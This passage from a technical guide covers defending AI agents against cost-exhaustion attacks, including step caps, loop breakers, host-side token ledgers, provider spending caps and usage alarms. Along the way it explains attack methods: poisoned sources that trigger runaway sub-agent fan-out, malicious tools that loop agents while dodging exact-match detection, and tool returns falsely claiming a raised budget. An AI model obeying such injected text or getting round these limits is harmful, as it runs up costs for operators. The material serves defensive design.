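The moderate setting, a cap of five turns, interrupted all 60 runs of legitimate work at turn 6. These runs covered 20 workflows of 8 to 12 steps, each run three times. A cap of five was bound to interrupt tasks of that length, but it could easily seem generous to someone who had only tested short lookups.

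The team then made the cap depend on how fast the context was growing, so that a long series of tool calls alone no longer stopped a run. This version interrupted none of the 60 runs. But the team had used the same 60 runs to design it, so the result doesn't show how often it would interrupt new work.

The evidence that the new cap stops attacks is even weaker. The full set of limits stopped all 41 replayed attacks, but the limits on input size and growth always acted first, so the step cap was never needed. In a separate test, the researchers built seven attack sequences, including four that kept growth low to test the step caps. The original, fixed caps stopped those four. A cap that relaxes when growth is low might let them continue until another limit takes effect, and the paper reports no test of this.

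With the new cap in place, the separate spending limit still stopped seven of the 60 runs, at a median of turn 13. No workflow had as many as 13 steps, so an operator should base a step limit on the turns recorded in benign runs rather than the number of steps in the plan. A fixed total well above the longest normal run is still a sensible backstop, because it doesn't depend on recognising an attack.

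### Limits on depth and breadth

An agent's step limit doesn't restrict the sub-agents it starts. Suppose every task may create b subtasks, each of these may do the same, and this continues for d levels. With one call per subtask, the total is

b + b² + … + b^d

| Subtasks per task | One level | Two levels | Three levels | Four levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 12 | 39 | 120 |
| 5 | 5 | 30 | 155 | 780 |
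| 10 | 10 | 110 | 1,110 | 11,110 |

If each task creates five subtasks, four levels produce 780 calls. Limiting the depth to two levels reduces this to 30, while keeping four levels but allowing only three subtasks per task reduces it to 120. It is usually better to restrict depth first, but a depth limit alone isn't enough if an attacker can influence the number of subtasks per task. A source that always lists 200 related topics could cause 40,200 calls in two levels. The host should therefore limit both depth and subtasks per task, and cap the total number of subtasks.

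Sub-agents should draw on the allowance of the agent that started them. Otherwise, thirty sub-agents with a limit of 20 steps each can take 600 steps in total without any of them exceeding its limit.

The security news outlet SC Media describes a simulation by the security company Forcepoint in which an AI research assistant consulted a poisoned source that kept suggesting further topics. Without limits, the assistant made 500 tool calls, which cost $10. With a call budget, a depth limit and a circuit breaker that reacted to excessive fan-out, it made one call, which cost $0.02.

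The tool was simulated, and Forcepoint chose both the ceiling of 500 calls and the price of $0.02 per call, so the $10 total follows from its assumptions. The protected assistant stopped after one lookup, which is unlikely to be enough for a research question, and the article mentions no legitimate run under the same limits. The demonstration explains the mechanism well but does not show how often these limits would interrupt real research. Forcepoint also told the outlet that it had not yet seen a real case.

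The flat price doesn't account for the growing context. In an OWASP scenario that the same article quotes, the cost per turn rises from roughly $0.001 on the first turn to about $0.50 by turn 100. If the cost rises linearly, the 100 turns cost about $25 in total, and a 50-turn limit would cut that to about $6.

### Limits that don't cover the loop

Most agent frameworks let operators limit the number of steps. LangChain has a maximum number of iterations, and its documentation warns that disabling it may cause an infinite loop. OpenAI's Agents SDK raises an error when a run exceeds its maximum number of turns. LangGraph has a recursion limit, and CrewAI has an iteration cap. Frameworks count steps differently. In LangGraph, for instance, a model call and the tool call that follows it can count as two steps. Operators should therefore set and test the limit instead of relying on a default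 or copying a value from another framework.

A limit on one part of a program doesn't guarantee that the whole program will stop. Suppose one agent writes an answer in at most ten turns, and a second agent evaluates it and sends it back if it isn't good enough. The ten-turn limit restarts with each attempt, so the process never ends if the evaluator never accepts an answer.

Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, built a program that searches source code for loops like this. It traces every path by which an agent can return to an earlier point, then checks whether the path includes resource-intensive calls or growing data and whether a limit covers the whole path. The program reported 74 cases in 6,549 public Python agent projects. The researchers read the code and confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects.

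| Pattern | Confirmed cases | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Retries without a limit | 17 | 10 |
| Repeated tool calls without a limit | 16 | 11 |
| Conversations between agents without a turn limit | 14 | 13 |
| Workflow loops without an effective limit | 9 | 8 |
| Messages that restart the agent | 7 | 2 |
| Repeated runs, delegation or evaluation | 5 | 4 |

The LiteRAG program asks a model for a plan until it receives one that it can read and accept. If it can't read a plan, it discards the error and asks again. An example assistant published by NVIDIA has a similar loop. When the model returns an empty answer, the program adds a request for a real one to the conversation and calls the model again, so each retry sends a longer conversation than the last.

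The 47 projects, 0.7% of the total, are a minimum. A comparison with two other methods found seven loops that the program had missed, and the program can't detect an agent that makes different calls without making progress. "Confirmed" means only that the code contains no effective limit, whether or not anyone saw the loop run forever or paid for it. The program did not report loops that a framework's default limit covered, so no default appeared to cover the ones it did report.

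OpenAI's Codex, a general-purpose coding agent, was a poor substitute for the specialised program. On the 264 projects with at least one suspicious loop, it found 50 of the 68 confirmed cases but raised 140 alerts, and in 75 projects it hit a time limit or an error. The specialised program also uses a language model to filter its results, and repeated runs found 68, 64 and 60 of the cases. Developers who use such a tool should run it more than once and still set a limit on the entire task.

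Many agents also rely on the model to signal when it has finished. *λ_A* (2026), a paper on a formal language for describing agents, examined 663 public configurations and found an explicit iteration cap in 86. Others may have relied on limits inside the framework. One alternative the paper lists is to stop when the model's output contains a particular phrase, but this can't replace a hard limit because the model may never write the phrase.

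### Loop breakers

A loop breaker is meant to detect a stuck agent before it reaches a hard limit. Repeated identical calls are the easiest sign to check. The host hashes the tool name and arguments of each call, as it does for deduplication, and stops the agent when the same hash has appeared a set number of times, for example five. SD Times describes a suspicious session with 127 identical requests and a bill of $200. At that average cost per request, a threshold of five would have stopped the session at about $8.

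Some repetition is legitimate, such as checking whether a job has finished, so status checks need a higher threshold or a tool that waits for the job to finish. A control's name can also be misleading. PolicyLayer, which sells controls for tool calls, gives an example rule called "repeated-argument detection" that allows ten web fetches per minute. As printed, the rule counts fetches without comparing their arguments, so it would stop an agent that reads eleven different pages in a minute but not one that fetches the same page nine times a minute for hours.

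An attacker can get past exact matching by changing the arguments. Some of the tools that Lee and colleagues built prompt the agent to make another call with a higher count each time, and others lead it through a series of stages and back to the first. The host can instead ignore the arguments and look for repeated sequences of tool names. But a coding agent that edits a file, runs the tests, and edits the file again also repeats a sequence, often for good reason.

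Ordinary tool calls may make a malicious cycle harder to recognise. Lee and colleagues tested a general-purpose agent with 14 malicious tools alone and with the same 14 among 100 ordinary tools. In most combinations of model and task, the mixed set increased token use at least as much as the malicious tools alone. For GLM-4.7 on a set of science questions, token use rose 10.8-fold with the mixed set and 6.1-fold with only the malicious tools. The researchers suspect that ordinary calls break up the pattern and delay the end of the run, but they didn't test this.

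Token use still rose by up to 15.4 times with a method that makes models reason more concisely, because the method shortens individual steps but does not limit their number. Monitoring answer quality would not have helped much either, because most models were about as accurate as before on the science questions while using between 2.5 and 10.8 times as many tokens.

The study has two limitations for anyone designing a defence. Malicious tools made up almost a quarter of the coding agent's tools, which is probably far more than an attacker could usually add. The limits were also very loose, at 1,000 turns per session and a tool-call depth of 20 per turn. The researchers did not test stricter limits or loop breakers, so the study shows what a breaker would have to catch but does not measure how well one would work.

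Repeated errors are another sign of a loop. The host can count failures for each tool and disable a tool for the rest of the task after, for example, three permanent errors. It should keep a total as well as a count of consecutive failures, because a tool that alternates between failing and succeeding would keep resetting the consecutive count. If a tool fails in many sessions, a shared circuit breaker can block all sessions' calls to it for a minute, then let one test call through. Counting errors doesn't catch a malicious tool that always reports success but returns nothing useful.

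To catch that, the host can check whether the task itself has moved forward. It might compare the files, the number of passing tests or the status of an order with their values several steps earlier. If nothing has changed for longer than in any benign run, the agent is probably stuck. The host has to compare facts it can verify, because a stuck agent may still add a line to its own notes at every step. This works well for repairing software or processing orders. It is much harder for research, where an agent may read for 30 steps before it writes anything. For research tasks, a cap on total steps may be the only dependable limit.

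## Enforcing the limits in one place

A limit on tokens, steps or time works only if some program refuses calls that would exceed it. That program could be the agent's tool server, the host, the operating system or the model provider's billing system. If each keeps a separate count, an agent can stay within every individual limit and still exceed the total the operator meant to allow. The main budget therefore needs a single record that covers every call, and the host is best placed to keep it.

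### Why the host and not the agent

A budget has to be enforced by a program that doesn't take instructions from the text the model reads. The easiest way to set a budget is to write it into the agent's instructions, for example "use no more than 50,000 tokens", but the model reads that limit alongside tool returns, and an attacker could write in one of them that the operator has raised the budget. The model also sees no running total unless the host supplies one, and its own estimates tend to be too low. Telling the model how much is left may still help it plan.

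Zhang and colleagues argue that only the host has all the information needed to enforce the limits. A tool server produces content and a provider counts the tokens it processes, but the host also has the task's state and authorised budget, and it chooses whether to make another call. Tools can declare the length of a result, and providers can report usage so far. The host should treat these figures as evidence, not as permission to spend. In one of the team's designs, the host releases extra money only after it has verified milestones itself, and it doesn't accept claims of progress from the model or a tool.

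| Place | What it can limit | What it can't limit |
|---|---|---|
| Tool server | The size and frequency of its own returns | Other tools and the model; an attacker may also control the server |
| Host | Every model and tool call it makes, by task, user and organisation | Calls made elsewhere with a stolen key; work inside a program the agent has started |
| Operating system | Processor time, memory, disk space and the number of running programs | Tokens and money spent at remote services |
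| Model provider | All use of the account, including use with a stolen key | Spending at other providers; waste within a task that stays under the account's limits |

Checks in the host take very little time. In 30 live sessions, Zhang and colleagues measured a median checking time of 0.031 milliseconds per session, compared with a median session length of 4.2 seconds. In a separate test with 25 attack sessions, the host stopped 23 before the next model call. The provider's limit on request size stopped the other two.

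### Limits in tool servers

Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the host gets a list of available tools from a tool server, sends a request when the model chooses one, and receives the result in a standard format. In the protocol's July 2026 revision, the server treats each request separately and the host maintains the conversation, so the server cannot directly determine how many times the model will reread a result.

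Zhang and colleagues collected 4,535 public code repositories for MCP servers and the components that carry messages to and from them, up to 30 March 2026. Of these, 3,830 contained usable source code in Python, JavaScript, TypeScript or Go. An automated search looked for text patterns that suggest any of four kinds of limit: on tokens or context, on rates, on turns or tool calls, and on cost. It found signs of at least one kind in 71 repositories, or 1.9%. Of those, 67 had one kind, four had two or three, and none had all four.

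The team manually checked 20 of the matches and 20 repositories without a match, and agreed with the program every time. With such a small sample, the program could still have missed safeguards in up to 14% of the repositories without a match, or about 520 of them, at 95% confidence and assuming the 20 were chosen at random. In a further search of 80 repositories without a match, the team found three with rate controls but considered these too generic to count. A server that only limits requests per minute may therefore appear in the results as having no safeguard.

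A scan of source code also can't detect limits in an outside library, a deployment's settings, a network gateway or the provider's account, and it can't show whether a limit in the code is switched on. More importantly, the scan covered tool servers and transport code, while the same paper argues that the budget belongs in the host. A tool server doesn't have the figures to enforce a cost budget for the whole session. The scan therefore reveals little about how many working agents have limits, but it is a good reason not to expect tool servers to supply them.

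### Reserving tokens before a call

Even a host that checks the token budget before every call can exceed it. Suppose a task has 30,000 tokens left and the host checks the remaining budget for two sub-agents at almost the same moment, as in Khan's fan-out cases. It finds 30,000 both times and sends both calls. If each call uses 25,000 tokens, the task exceeds its budget by 20,000. With ten sub-agents, the excess would be 220,000.

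The reservations described in the section on quotas prevent this. When the host reserves 25,000 tokens for the first call, the available balance falls to 5,000, so the host refuses the second call. If the first call uses only 4,000, the host returns the other 21,000. The balance is then 26,000, and the second sub-agent can make its call.

The check and the deduction have to be an indivisible operation. Otherwise two requests could both pass the check before the host deducts either amount, and the same fault would return. Many databases can do this with one command that subtracts an amount only if the balance is large enough. A host that runs on several machines needs one shared ledger.

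In the design by Chen and colleagues, the gateway inside the host handles a model call in four stages:

1. The gateway reserves tokens for the complete request and the longest permitted output, with a margin for counting errors. It saves a record of the reservation before sending anything.
2. It dispatches the call and records that the call is under way. If the connection breaks and the outcome is unclear, the reservation stays in place until the gateway has established what happened, and the gateway doesn't simply send the call again.
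3. It settles the cost from the provider's usage record, whether the call succeeded or failed, and returns any unused tokens to the account they came from.
4. It releases the result to the agent after checking that the agent may have it and that the call had no unexpected side effects. The gateway can withhold a result that the operator has already paid for.

Tool calls that use no model tokens go through the same stages, but the gateway applies separate limits to their number, duration and result size. In the experiments, for example, each tool call had a timeout of 120 seconds.

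At every moment the ledger satisfies

total cap = settled spending + reservations in flight + unspent credit in all accounts

This design has one account for each active subtask, one for tokens that the host hasn't yet allocated, and one for recovery after an interruption. Here is a run with a cap of 100,000 tokens, in which one subtask gets a budget of 30,000 and makes two calls.

| Event | Settled | In flight | Subtask | Unallocated | Recovery |
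|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The run starts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90,000 | 10,000 |
| The subtask gets its budget | 0 | 0 | 30,000 | 60,000 | 10,000 |
| The host reserves 6,000 for call 1 | 0 | 6,000 | 24,000 | 60,000 | 10,000 |
| Call 1 uses 2,500 | 2,500 | 0 | 27,500 | 60,000 | 10,000 |
| The host reserves 7,500 for call 2 | 2,500 | 7,500 | 20,000 | 60,000 | 10,000 |
| Call 2 uses 4,100 | 6,600 | 0 | 23,400 | 60,000 | 10,000 |
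| The host confirms that the subtask is complete | 6,600 | 0 | 0 | 83,400 | 10,000 |

Each row adds up to 100,000, because tokens only move from one column to another. The settled total can therefore never exceed the cap, as long as no call uses more than its reservation. If the provider reports that a call did, the gateway stops the run, but that run may already have exceeded the cap. A call could exceed its reservation if the provider never received the output limit, a fault that Khan's catalogue documents in several frameworks.

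Reservations also tie up tokens that most calls won't use. If a call has 4,000 input tokens and may produce 16,000 output tokens, it reserves 20,000, so a pool of 100,000 can support only five such calls at once. The host would delay or refuse any others, even if each call ends up using only 5,000 tokens and the pool could have covered 20 of them. A lower output limit reduces this problem.

A simpler design adds up the cost after each call and stops the agent once the total exceeds the limit. Zhang and colleagues tested a spending limit that works this way. With the limit at $0.10, an attack built to produce long outputs reached $0.105. Another attack reached $0.127 when the researchers switched off the rule that would have caught it earlier. If calls run one after another, the excess is at most the cost of the last call, which many operators could accept, but with parallel sub-agents, every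 call already under way can add to the excess.

No experiment isolates the benefit of reservations. Chen and colleagues tested their framework as a whole, and the only part they removed for comparison was recovery. The bound on spending follows from the arithmetic, but only if token counts are accurate and every call passes through the gateway.

### One budget, however many attempts

Even with an accurate ledger, an attacker can make a task exceed its limit if the agent gets a new budget after each failure. Suppose a task has a budget of 50,000 tokens and the host allows ten attempts, each with the full budget. A tool that always fails near the end of an attempt can make the task use nearly 500,000 tokens. For the same reason, starting or renaming a sub-agent must not add to the task's budget.

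Chen and colleagues avoid this by attaching each budget to a subtask instead of to an agent, a process or a session. The agent can't add a subtask with its own budget. If it restarts, makes a new plan or is renamed, it can use only what remains of the existing budget, plus the limited recovery account.

The record of these grants has to survive a crash. If the host keeps it only in memory, anyone who can crash the host can also reset its recorded usage to zero. After a restart, the host should load the saved record and keep the reservations for calls whose outcome is still unknown.

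A fixed list of subtasks suits customer service, where the operator can describe the steps in advance. A research agent often has to create subtasks as it works, so the host can instead give the whole task one budget that all sub-agents share. This limits total use but allows one sub-agent to take most of the budget. Neither arrangement stops a user or a scheduled job from resubmitting the same task as a new one, so the user's cap has to cover that case.

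### Nested limits

A call has to fit within every limit that applies to it. Suppose a task has 40,000 tokens left, the user has 25,000, and the organisation has 2 million. If the next call could use 30,000, the host should refuse it because of the user's limit. The host should reserve the tokens at all three levels in one operation, so that a refusal at one level doesn't leave a deduction at another.

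The component that enforces the limits should also record which limit caused a refusal, as the host does in the design by Chen and colleagues. Otherwise an administrator may repeatedly raise the task's budget when it is the user's budget that has run out. Their host doesn't shrink a budget to make it fit, or shorten the permitted output to admit a call that would otherwise exceed a limit. An agent whose budget was silently reduced could start work it can't finish.

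The host always applies the lowest limit, so a typing error in a user's settings can't raise spending above the team's limit. If the team may spend $30 a day, a member who sets a personal limit of $10 stops at $10, and one who enters $50 stops at $30. The same rule applies to sub-agents, so an agent with 40,000 tokens can give a sub-agent 10,000 of them, but not 60,000.

### Customers who share a quota

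A company that offers an agent to many customers often makes all its model calls through one provider account. If one customer's agent gets stuck in a loop and uses up the account's allowance, the provider refuses all the customers' calls.

Suppose the account allows a million tokens a minute and serves 20 customers. Equal shares of 50,000 would prevent one customer's use from affecting another's, but a busy customer couldn't use capacity that others leave idle. As a compromise, the host could guarantee each customer 30,000, or 600,000 in total, and put the remaining 400,000 in a shared pool, with each customer limited to 100,000 from the pool. A runaway agent could then use at most 130,000 tokens a minute, and every other customer would keep the guaranteed 30,000. The guarantee holds only if the host never lends out the guaranteed shares, so some capacity still goes unused.

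Separate projects at the provider may not fully isolate customers from one another. According to its documentation, Google determines usage tiers, rate limits and billing-account caps for Gemini for each billing account, so two projects under the same account can have separate spending caps and still hit the same account-wide cap. A customer that needs strict separation needs its own billing account, and the host needs to keep that customer's key separate from the others.

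### Code that the agent runs

A coding agent can write and start a program that uses no tokens but fills the machine's memory or disk. This appears in the host's ledger as a single tool call. The host should therefore run such programs in a container (an isolated environment on the same machine) or a virtual machine, and let the operating system limit what they use. On Linux, control groups can limit processor time, memory and the number of processes (running programs). Disk space needs a separate quota or a fixed-size volume.

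| Resource | What happens at the limit | What the operator still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Processor time | The program runs more slowly | A timeout, because a slow program can run forever |
| Memory | The system usually ends a program in the group | An error message that tells the agent why |
| Processes | The system refuses to start another | A way to end those already running |
| Disk space | Further writes fail | A rule for what to delete |

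The limit on processes matters because a faulty program can keep starting copies of itself. If the number of copies doubles every second, one becomes over 1,000 in ten seconds, and the machine may soon be too busy for anyone to log in and stop the program. A limit of 200 halts the growth within eight seconds.

Operators should set memory limits from benign runs, like other quotas, but base them on peak use rather than the average, because building software can take several gigabytes for a few seconds and very little otherwise. On a machine with 64 gigabytes, ten containers with 4 gigabytes each leave 24 for everything else. The host and its ledger should run outside the containers, so the agent's code can't slow down or crash the program that enforces the budget.

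Stopping a container also stops every program inside it, including background processes the agent left running, so the host doesn't have to track them one by one.

If the agent's code can read the model provider's key, it could also call the provider directly, bypassing the gateway and leaving no record in the ledger. Chen and colleagues assume that the platform keeps the keys out of the agent's reach. Blocking connections from the container to model providers adds protection in case a key ends up in a file by mistake. The limits Chen and colleagues published cover calls, steps and time but not memory or disk space, so their experiments don't show how often memory or disk limits would interrupt legitimate programs.

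### Alerts and the stolen Gemini key

A hard limit stops spending at a threshold, while an alert only tells somebody that spending has passed it. Relying on an alert alone can be very expensive if a thief uses a stolen key, because those calls don't go through the host and it can't block them.

In February 2026 a small software company reported $82,314.44 in charges over 48 hours for Gemini, Google's family of models. Its usual bill was $180 a month. Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges* relies on the victim's Reddit post. Techzine's *Misused Gemini API key results in sky-high AI costs for startup* cites a report by The Register, which describes a company of three developers in Mexico and dates the charges to 11 and 12 February. Most of the charges were for models that generate images and text. Both accounts originate with the victim, so the details aren't independently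 confirmed, and the news reports don't establish whether the company had to pay.

The charges averaged about $1,715 an hour, or $29 a minute. At that rate, an alert set at $360, twice the normal monthly bill, would have gone out after 13 minutes. If the developers had been asleep and had not revoked the key until eight hours after the alert, they would have owed about $14,000. A hard limit of $500 that took ten minutes to take effect would have stopped the charges at about $790.

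A fast response doesn't always help, because billing data can arrive late. TechRadar's *'$15K bill destroyed a solo developer's startup'* describes a developer who revoked a key within minutes of a billing alert, but charges that had not yet appeared in the billing data had already built up. According to the article, developers had put Google keys for services such as Maps into public web pages, as Google's guidance allowed, and some of those keys later gave access to Gemini as well. It isn't clear whether the Mexican company lost its key this way.

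Other victims noticed much later. *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that in March attackers stole a key from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and used $600,000 worth of credits. METR wasn't paying for the tokens, and nobody noticed for weeks. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) cites a Google report that some victims faced more than $100,000 in charges in a single day, and that some victims' total charges reached $1 million. Thieves also resell the access, so many people can use one stolen key at once.

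In the Google forum thread *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini*, a developer says it would have helped to restrict the API key to the services the application needs and to have a hard spending cap at the provider.

### Spending caps at the provider

Google offered no such cap when the key was stolen. According to PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs*, developers had worked for years without a hard limit on Google's AI services. Google introduced one a month after the theft, and Stephen and Babar (2026) describe how it works in *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*. A project's owner sets a monthly dollar limit. The cap takes effect after a delay of about ten minutes, and the customer pays for anything spent in the meantime. A separate cap, which Google sets according to the customer's usage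 tier, covers the whole billing account.

More caps followed in the summer. *Google Cloud adds AI spend caps & early anomaly alerts* (Mitchell, 2026) covers the Google Cloud cap. The other dates below come from *Google shipped hard monthly spend caps for AI agents* (Baker, 2026), an article on the website of Torii, which has a commercial interest in tracking software spending.

| Date in 2026 | Service | What the control covers |
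|---|---|---|
| 16 March | Google's Gemini API | A project's spending per month |
| 18 June | OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise | Usage per month, in place of an earlier weekly limit |
| 2 July | Anthropic's Claude for enterprises | Spending limits that a customer's own software can manage |
| 22 July | OpenAI's API | A project's or organisation's spending |
| 29 July (reported) | Google Cloud | Selected services within a project |
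| 6 August | Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore | A single agent run |
| 26 August | Google's Gemini Enterprise | Spending per month |

According to Baker, OpenAI offered hard limits on its API, removed them earlier in 2026 and then brought them back. An operator who relies on a provider's cap should therefore check from time to time that it still exists.

A monthly cap is slow to stop a single runaway task. If a project normally costs $180 a month and has a cap of $500, a runaway task can use nearly all of the cap in one night early in the month. Once the rest is spent, every application in the project stops working until the owner raises the cap or the month ends. Giving each application its own project and key limits the damage to one application. Each cap also covers only one provider, so an organisation with a $1,000 cap at each of three providers can spend $3,000. The host's ledger can hold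 the total to $1,000, but only for calls that go through the host.

Users have reported caps that allowed overspending and caps that blocked calls too early. In *~500$ in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a Vite-built client bundle*, a thread on Google's forum, one user writes that spending reached €1,006.55 despite a €600 cap. A ten-minute delay could explain this only if the project was spending about €40 a minute, somewhat faster than the average in the February theft. In *429 RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED "monthly spending cap exceeded" despite cap set to ¥20,000* (2026), another user describes 15 hours of refused calls when the project had used only ¥9,089. Both complaints are unverified, and another limit on the account could have caused the refusals. An operator can test a cap fairly cheaply by setting a very low one on a spare project and recording how much the project has spent when the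 calls stop.

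## Monitoring usage and setting alarms

A cap can stop an agent without showing what went wrong. If a project reaches its cap, the operator has to find out whether a customer was unusually busy, a tool kept failing or an attacker was responsible. The host can record what each call uses to help find the cause, and use the same records to warn someone well before spending reaches the cap.

### What to record

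| When | What to record | What it helps to find |
|---|---|---|
| Each model call | Model, fresh input, cached input and output tokens, cost | The kind of token behind a large bill |
| Each model call | Growth of the input since the previous call | Long tool returns that the host has kept |
| Each tool call | Tool, size of the return, duration, type of error | Tools that are slow, keep failing or return too much |
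| Every call | Task, session, user, organisation, and the agent that started this one | Who or what caused the usage |
| Each session | Totals, number of calls, outcome, any limit reached | Sessions that cost too much for their kind of task |

Each kind of token needs its own field because their prices differ so much. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) made 2,700 runs of the model Kimi K3 on five programming tasks. Output made up 2.7% of the tokens but 51.1% of the cost, because 96.3% of the input came from the cache at a discount. Doubling the output would have raised the token total by less than 3% and the bill by about half. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, Bai and colleagues found that cached input was the largest cost in every phase of the work because there was so much of it.

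The records also need to cover calls to helper models. *Where Do the Tokens Go?* (2026) compares agents that look for security flaws in software. Their average use ranged from about 1 million to 14.5 million tokens per task, depending on the setup. In one setup, helper calls used more tokens than the main model did when locating code, reasoning about it and running it.

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for monitoring software. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* gives standard names to many of these fields, including cached tokens, the conversation, the agent and the type of error. This makes records from several frameworks easier to combine, although the conventions are still in development and may change. Providers also differ in whether their input token counts include cached tokens, so the host has to apply one definition before adding the counts up.

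Recording message text is optional under the conventions. Logging the whole input of every call wastes storage because each input repeats the earlier ones. Logging only the new content would reduce the log for the 20-call session in the first section from 230,000 tokens to 21,000.

Developers can spot a stuck agent from even basic records. *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (2026) describes agents that investigate failed software tests. During development, the team tracked duration, cost and tokens, and live monitoring helped them find agents that repeated tool calls or made no progress towards a final report.

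### Why account totals hide the cause

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of three agents that together cost $22,500 a month, at an average of $0.05 per query. An alert set at $25,000 doesn't go off, and the total doesn't show that somebody has sent 1,000 unusually expensive queries. If each of those cost $2, they would account for $2,000 of the bill, which could easily be mistaken for the effect of a busy month.

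The paper suggests an alert for any query above $0.05, which would flag all 1,000 queries at once. But $0.05 is the average, so the alert would probably flag many ordinary queries too. A threshold of $0.50 would still catch queries that cost $2. The operator could then group the flagged queries by user and tool to check for a common source.

Sub-agents need the identifier of the task that started them. Without it, a task that creates 200 sub-agents looks like 200 cheap, unrelated sessions.

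Someone also has to check the usage figures. A Forcepoint researcher quoted in TechRadar's *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high?* says that security teams rarely watch billing dashboards and finance teams rarely review how agents work. Forcepoint sells security products, but the division of work she describes is plausible. An alarm about an agent's spending should go to someone who can read its session records and has permission to stop the agent.

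### Fixed thresholds, baselines and trends

A fixed threshold works best for a resource with a hard limit, such as a disk or a monthly budget. AWS recommends an alarm when the context reaches 80% of the model's maximum, so that the host can shorten it before the agent runs out of room. This protects the agent's reasoning more than it limits spending. On a model that can read a million tokens, the alarm would go off at 800,000, when each further call is already very expensive.

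For cost, it is usually better to compare a session with normal sessions of the same kind. When Smékal repeated a task with the same instructions and settings, the typical geometric standard deviation of the cost, which measures variation in ratios instead of dollars, was 1.34. If costs followed a log-normal distribution, about one run in 740 would cost more than 1.34³, or 2.4, times the median. Real costs probably have a longer tail, given the thirtyfold differences that Bai and colleagues saw between some runs, so an alarm threshold of 2.4 times the median is a starting point to check against benign runs.

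The spread in dollars grew almost in proportion to the average cost, so the alarm threshold should be a multiple of the baseline. A fixed margin of 20 cents might be generous for a task that costs 10 cents and far too tight for one that costs $2. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) repeated each task ten times and warns that a difference of around 10% on a single task may be noise.

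A baseline also has to match the agent's settings. In Smékal's runs, average cost rose from $0.12 at the lowest reasoning effort to $0.56 at the highest. Cutting a detailed task description to a short user story raised the cost by 30% on average, and by 115% on one task. With one baseline for all effort levels, the host would either flag ordinary high-effort runs or miss a fourfold increase at low effort.

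A single trial run can provide a rough baseline for a new task. Smékal used the costs of four tasks to learn how settings affect cost, then ran a fifth task once, for about 11 cents. The typical error in predicting the fifth task's average cost under other settings was 36%, compared with 161% without the trial run. The prediction had to be multiplied by 1.9 to cover 90% of the settings. These figures come from only five tasks and one model, so an operator should replace the estimate as soon as real runs are available.

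To catch slow changes across sessions, the operator should also set a third kind of alarm, which compares current sessions with a fixed reference period. Suppose an agent loads its saved memories into every call and they grow by 100 tokens a day. After 90 days, each call reads an extra 9,000 tokens, and a 20-call session uses 180,000 more than before. Comparing each day with the previous one would miss this growth, and a baseline that the host updates every week would rise along with the memories. AWS likewise recommends tracking growth rates, because steady growth rarely triggers a threshold alarm.

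### A rule based on growth

Zhang and colleagues tested a rule that looks for sudden growth within a session. After each turn, the host subtracts the previous input from the current one. At the team's moderate setting, it stops the session if either of these is true:

- the input has grown by more than 10,000 tokens;
- the input has grown by more than 2,000 tokens and by more than three times the size of the first input.

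Suppose the input grows by 5,000 tokens in one turn. If the first input was 1,500 tokens, the rule stops the session because the growth exceeds three times that amount (4,500). If the first input was 6,000 tokens, the session continues because the growth is below both three times that amount (18,000) and 10,000.

With p₁ as the size of the first input, the two conditions amount to a single threshold:

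growth allowed in one turn = min( 10,000, max( 2,000, 3·p₁ ) )

The comparison with the first input therefore matters only when that input is between about 670 and 3,330 tokens. Below that range the threshold is always 2,000 tokens, and above it always 10,000. Many working agents start with several thousand tokens of instructions and tool descriptions, so for them the rule is just a limit of 10,000 tokens per turn. Sessions in DoW-Bench begin with a trigger of 2 to 10 tokens, so the lower thresholds probably apply much more often there.

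### How accurate the rule is

The growth rule stopped 2 of 1,050 benign runs (0.19%). The 1,050 runs came from 210 scenarios, each run on five combinations of provider and model, so they were less varied than 1,050 separate scenarios would be. They were also short, averaging just over three turns, and 66 had only one turn and could not trigger the rule. The rule stopped none of a separate set of 60 longer workflows.

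Both false alarms came from sessions with very small first inputs. The team eliminated these alarms by treating any first input below 768 tokens as 768, which raises the lowest threshold from 2,000 to 2,304 tokens. The input in both sessions had therefore grown by little more than 2,000 tokens, or about three pages of text. Since the researchers chose this adjustment after seeing the false alarms, its perfect score on the same runs is weak evidence of how it would perform on new ones.

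They compared the adjusted rule with a flat ceiling of 20,000 tokens, using one recorded attack of each of their six types.

| | Benign runs stopped | Average turn at which the attack stopped | Share of the attack's cost already spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted growth rule | 0 of 1,050 | 2.33 | 5.1% |
| Ceiling of 20,000 tokens | 0 of 1,050 | 4.67 | 26.1% |

The growth rule limits the damage better, because the attacker consumes about a fifth as much before the session ends. The ceiling is simpler and also stopped every attack, but it raised no false alarms on benign runs only because those runs were short. It would stop the ordinary 20-call session from the first section, which reaches 21,000 input tokens by its last call. The growth rule would let that session finish, because its input grows by only 1,000 tokens per turn.

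Operators would have to set a higher threshold for agents that often read long documents. Bai and colleagues traced a programming session call by call and found that the cost jumped whenever the agent opened files or ran tests. Petrova and colleagues found that code-review tools often return long results, so an agent that uses them could exceed 10,000 tokens of growth several times a day in normal use.

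### What a low false-alarm rate means at scale

A service that runs 100,000 sessions a day with a false alarm rate of 0.19% would get about 190 false alarms a day. If ten of the sessions are attacks and the rule catches them all, there are 200 alarms and one in twenty is real. Checking them at five minutes each would take over 16 hours, about a full working day for two people.

The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on how common attacks are. With 1,000 attacks a day, about five in six alarms from the same rule would be real. With one attack a day, about one in 190 would be, and the people checking them would soon stop expecting to find anything.

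Two false alarms are also too few to estimate the rate precisely. If the 1,050 runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 0.02% to 0.7%, or between 23 and 690 false alarms a day. The real uncertainty is probably larger because the runs share the same 210 scenarios.

A second check can reduce the number of alarms that reach a person. For example, the host could wait to alert anyone until the session has also cost three times the usual amount for its task. If this removed nine-tenths of the false alarms and one real alarm, 19 false and nine real alarms would remain, so about one in three would be real. However, the host would miss one attack and respond later to the other nine.

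### Growth below the threshold

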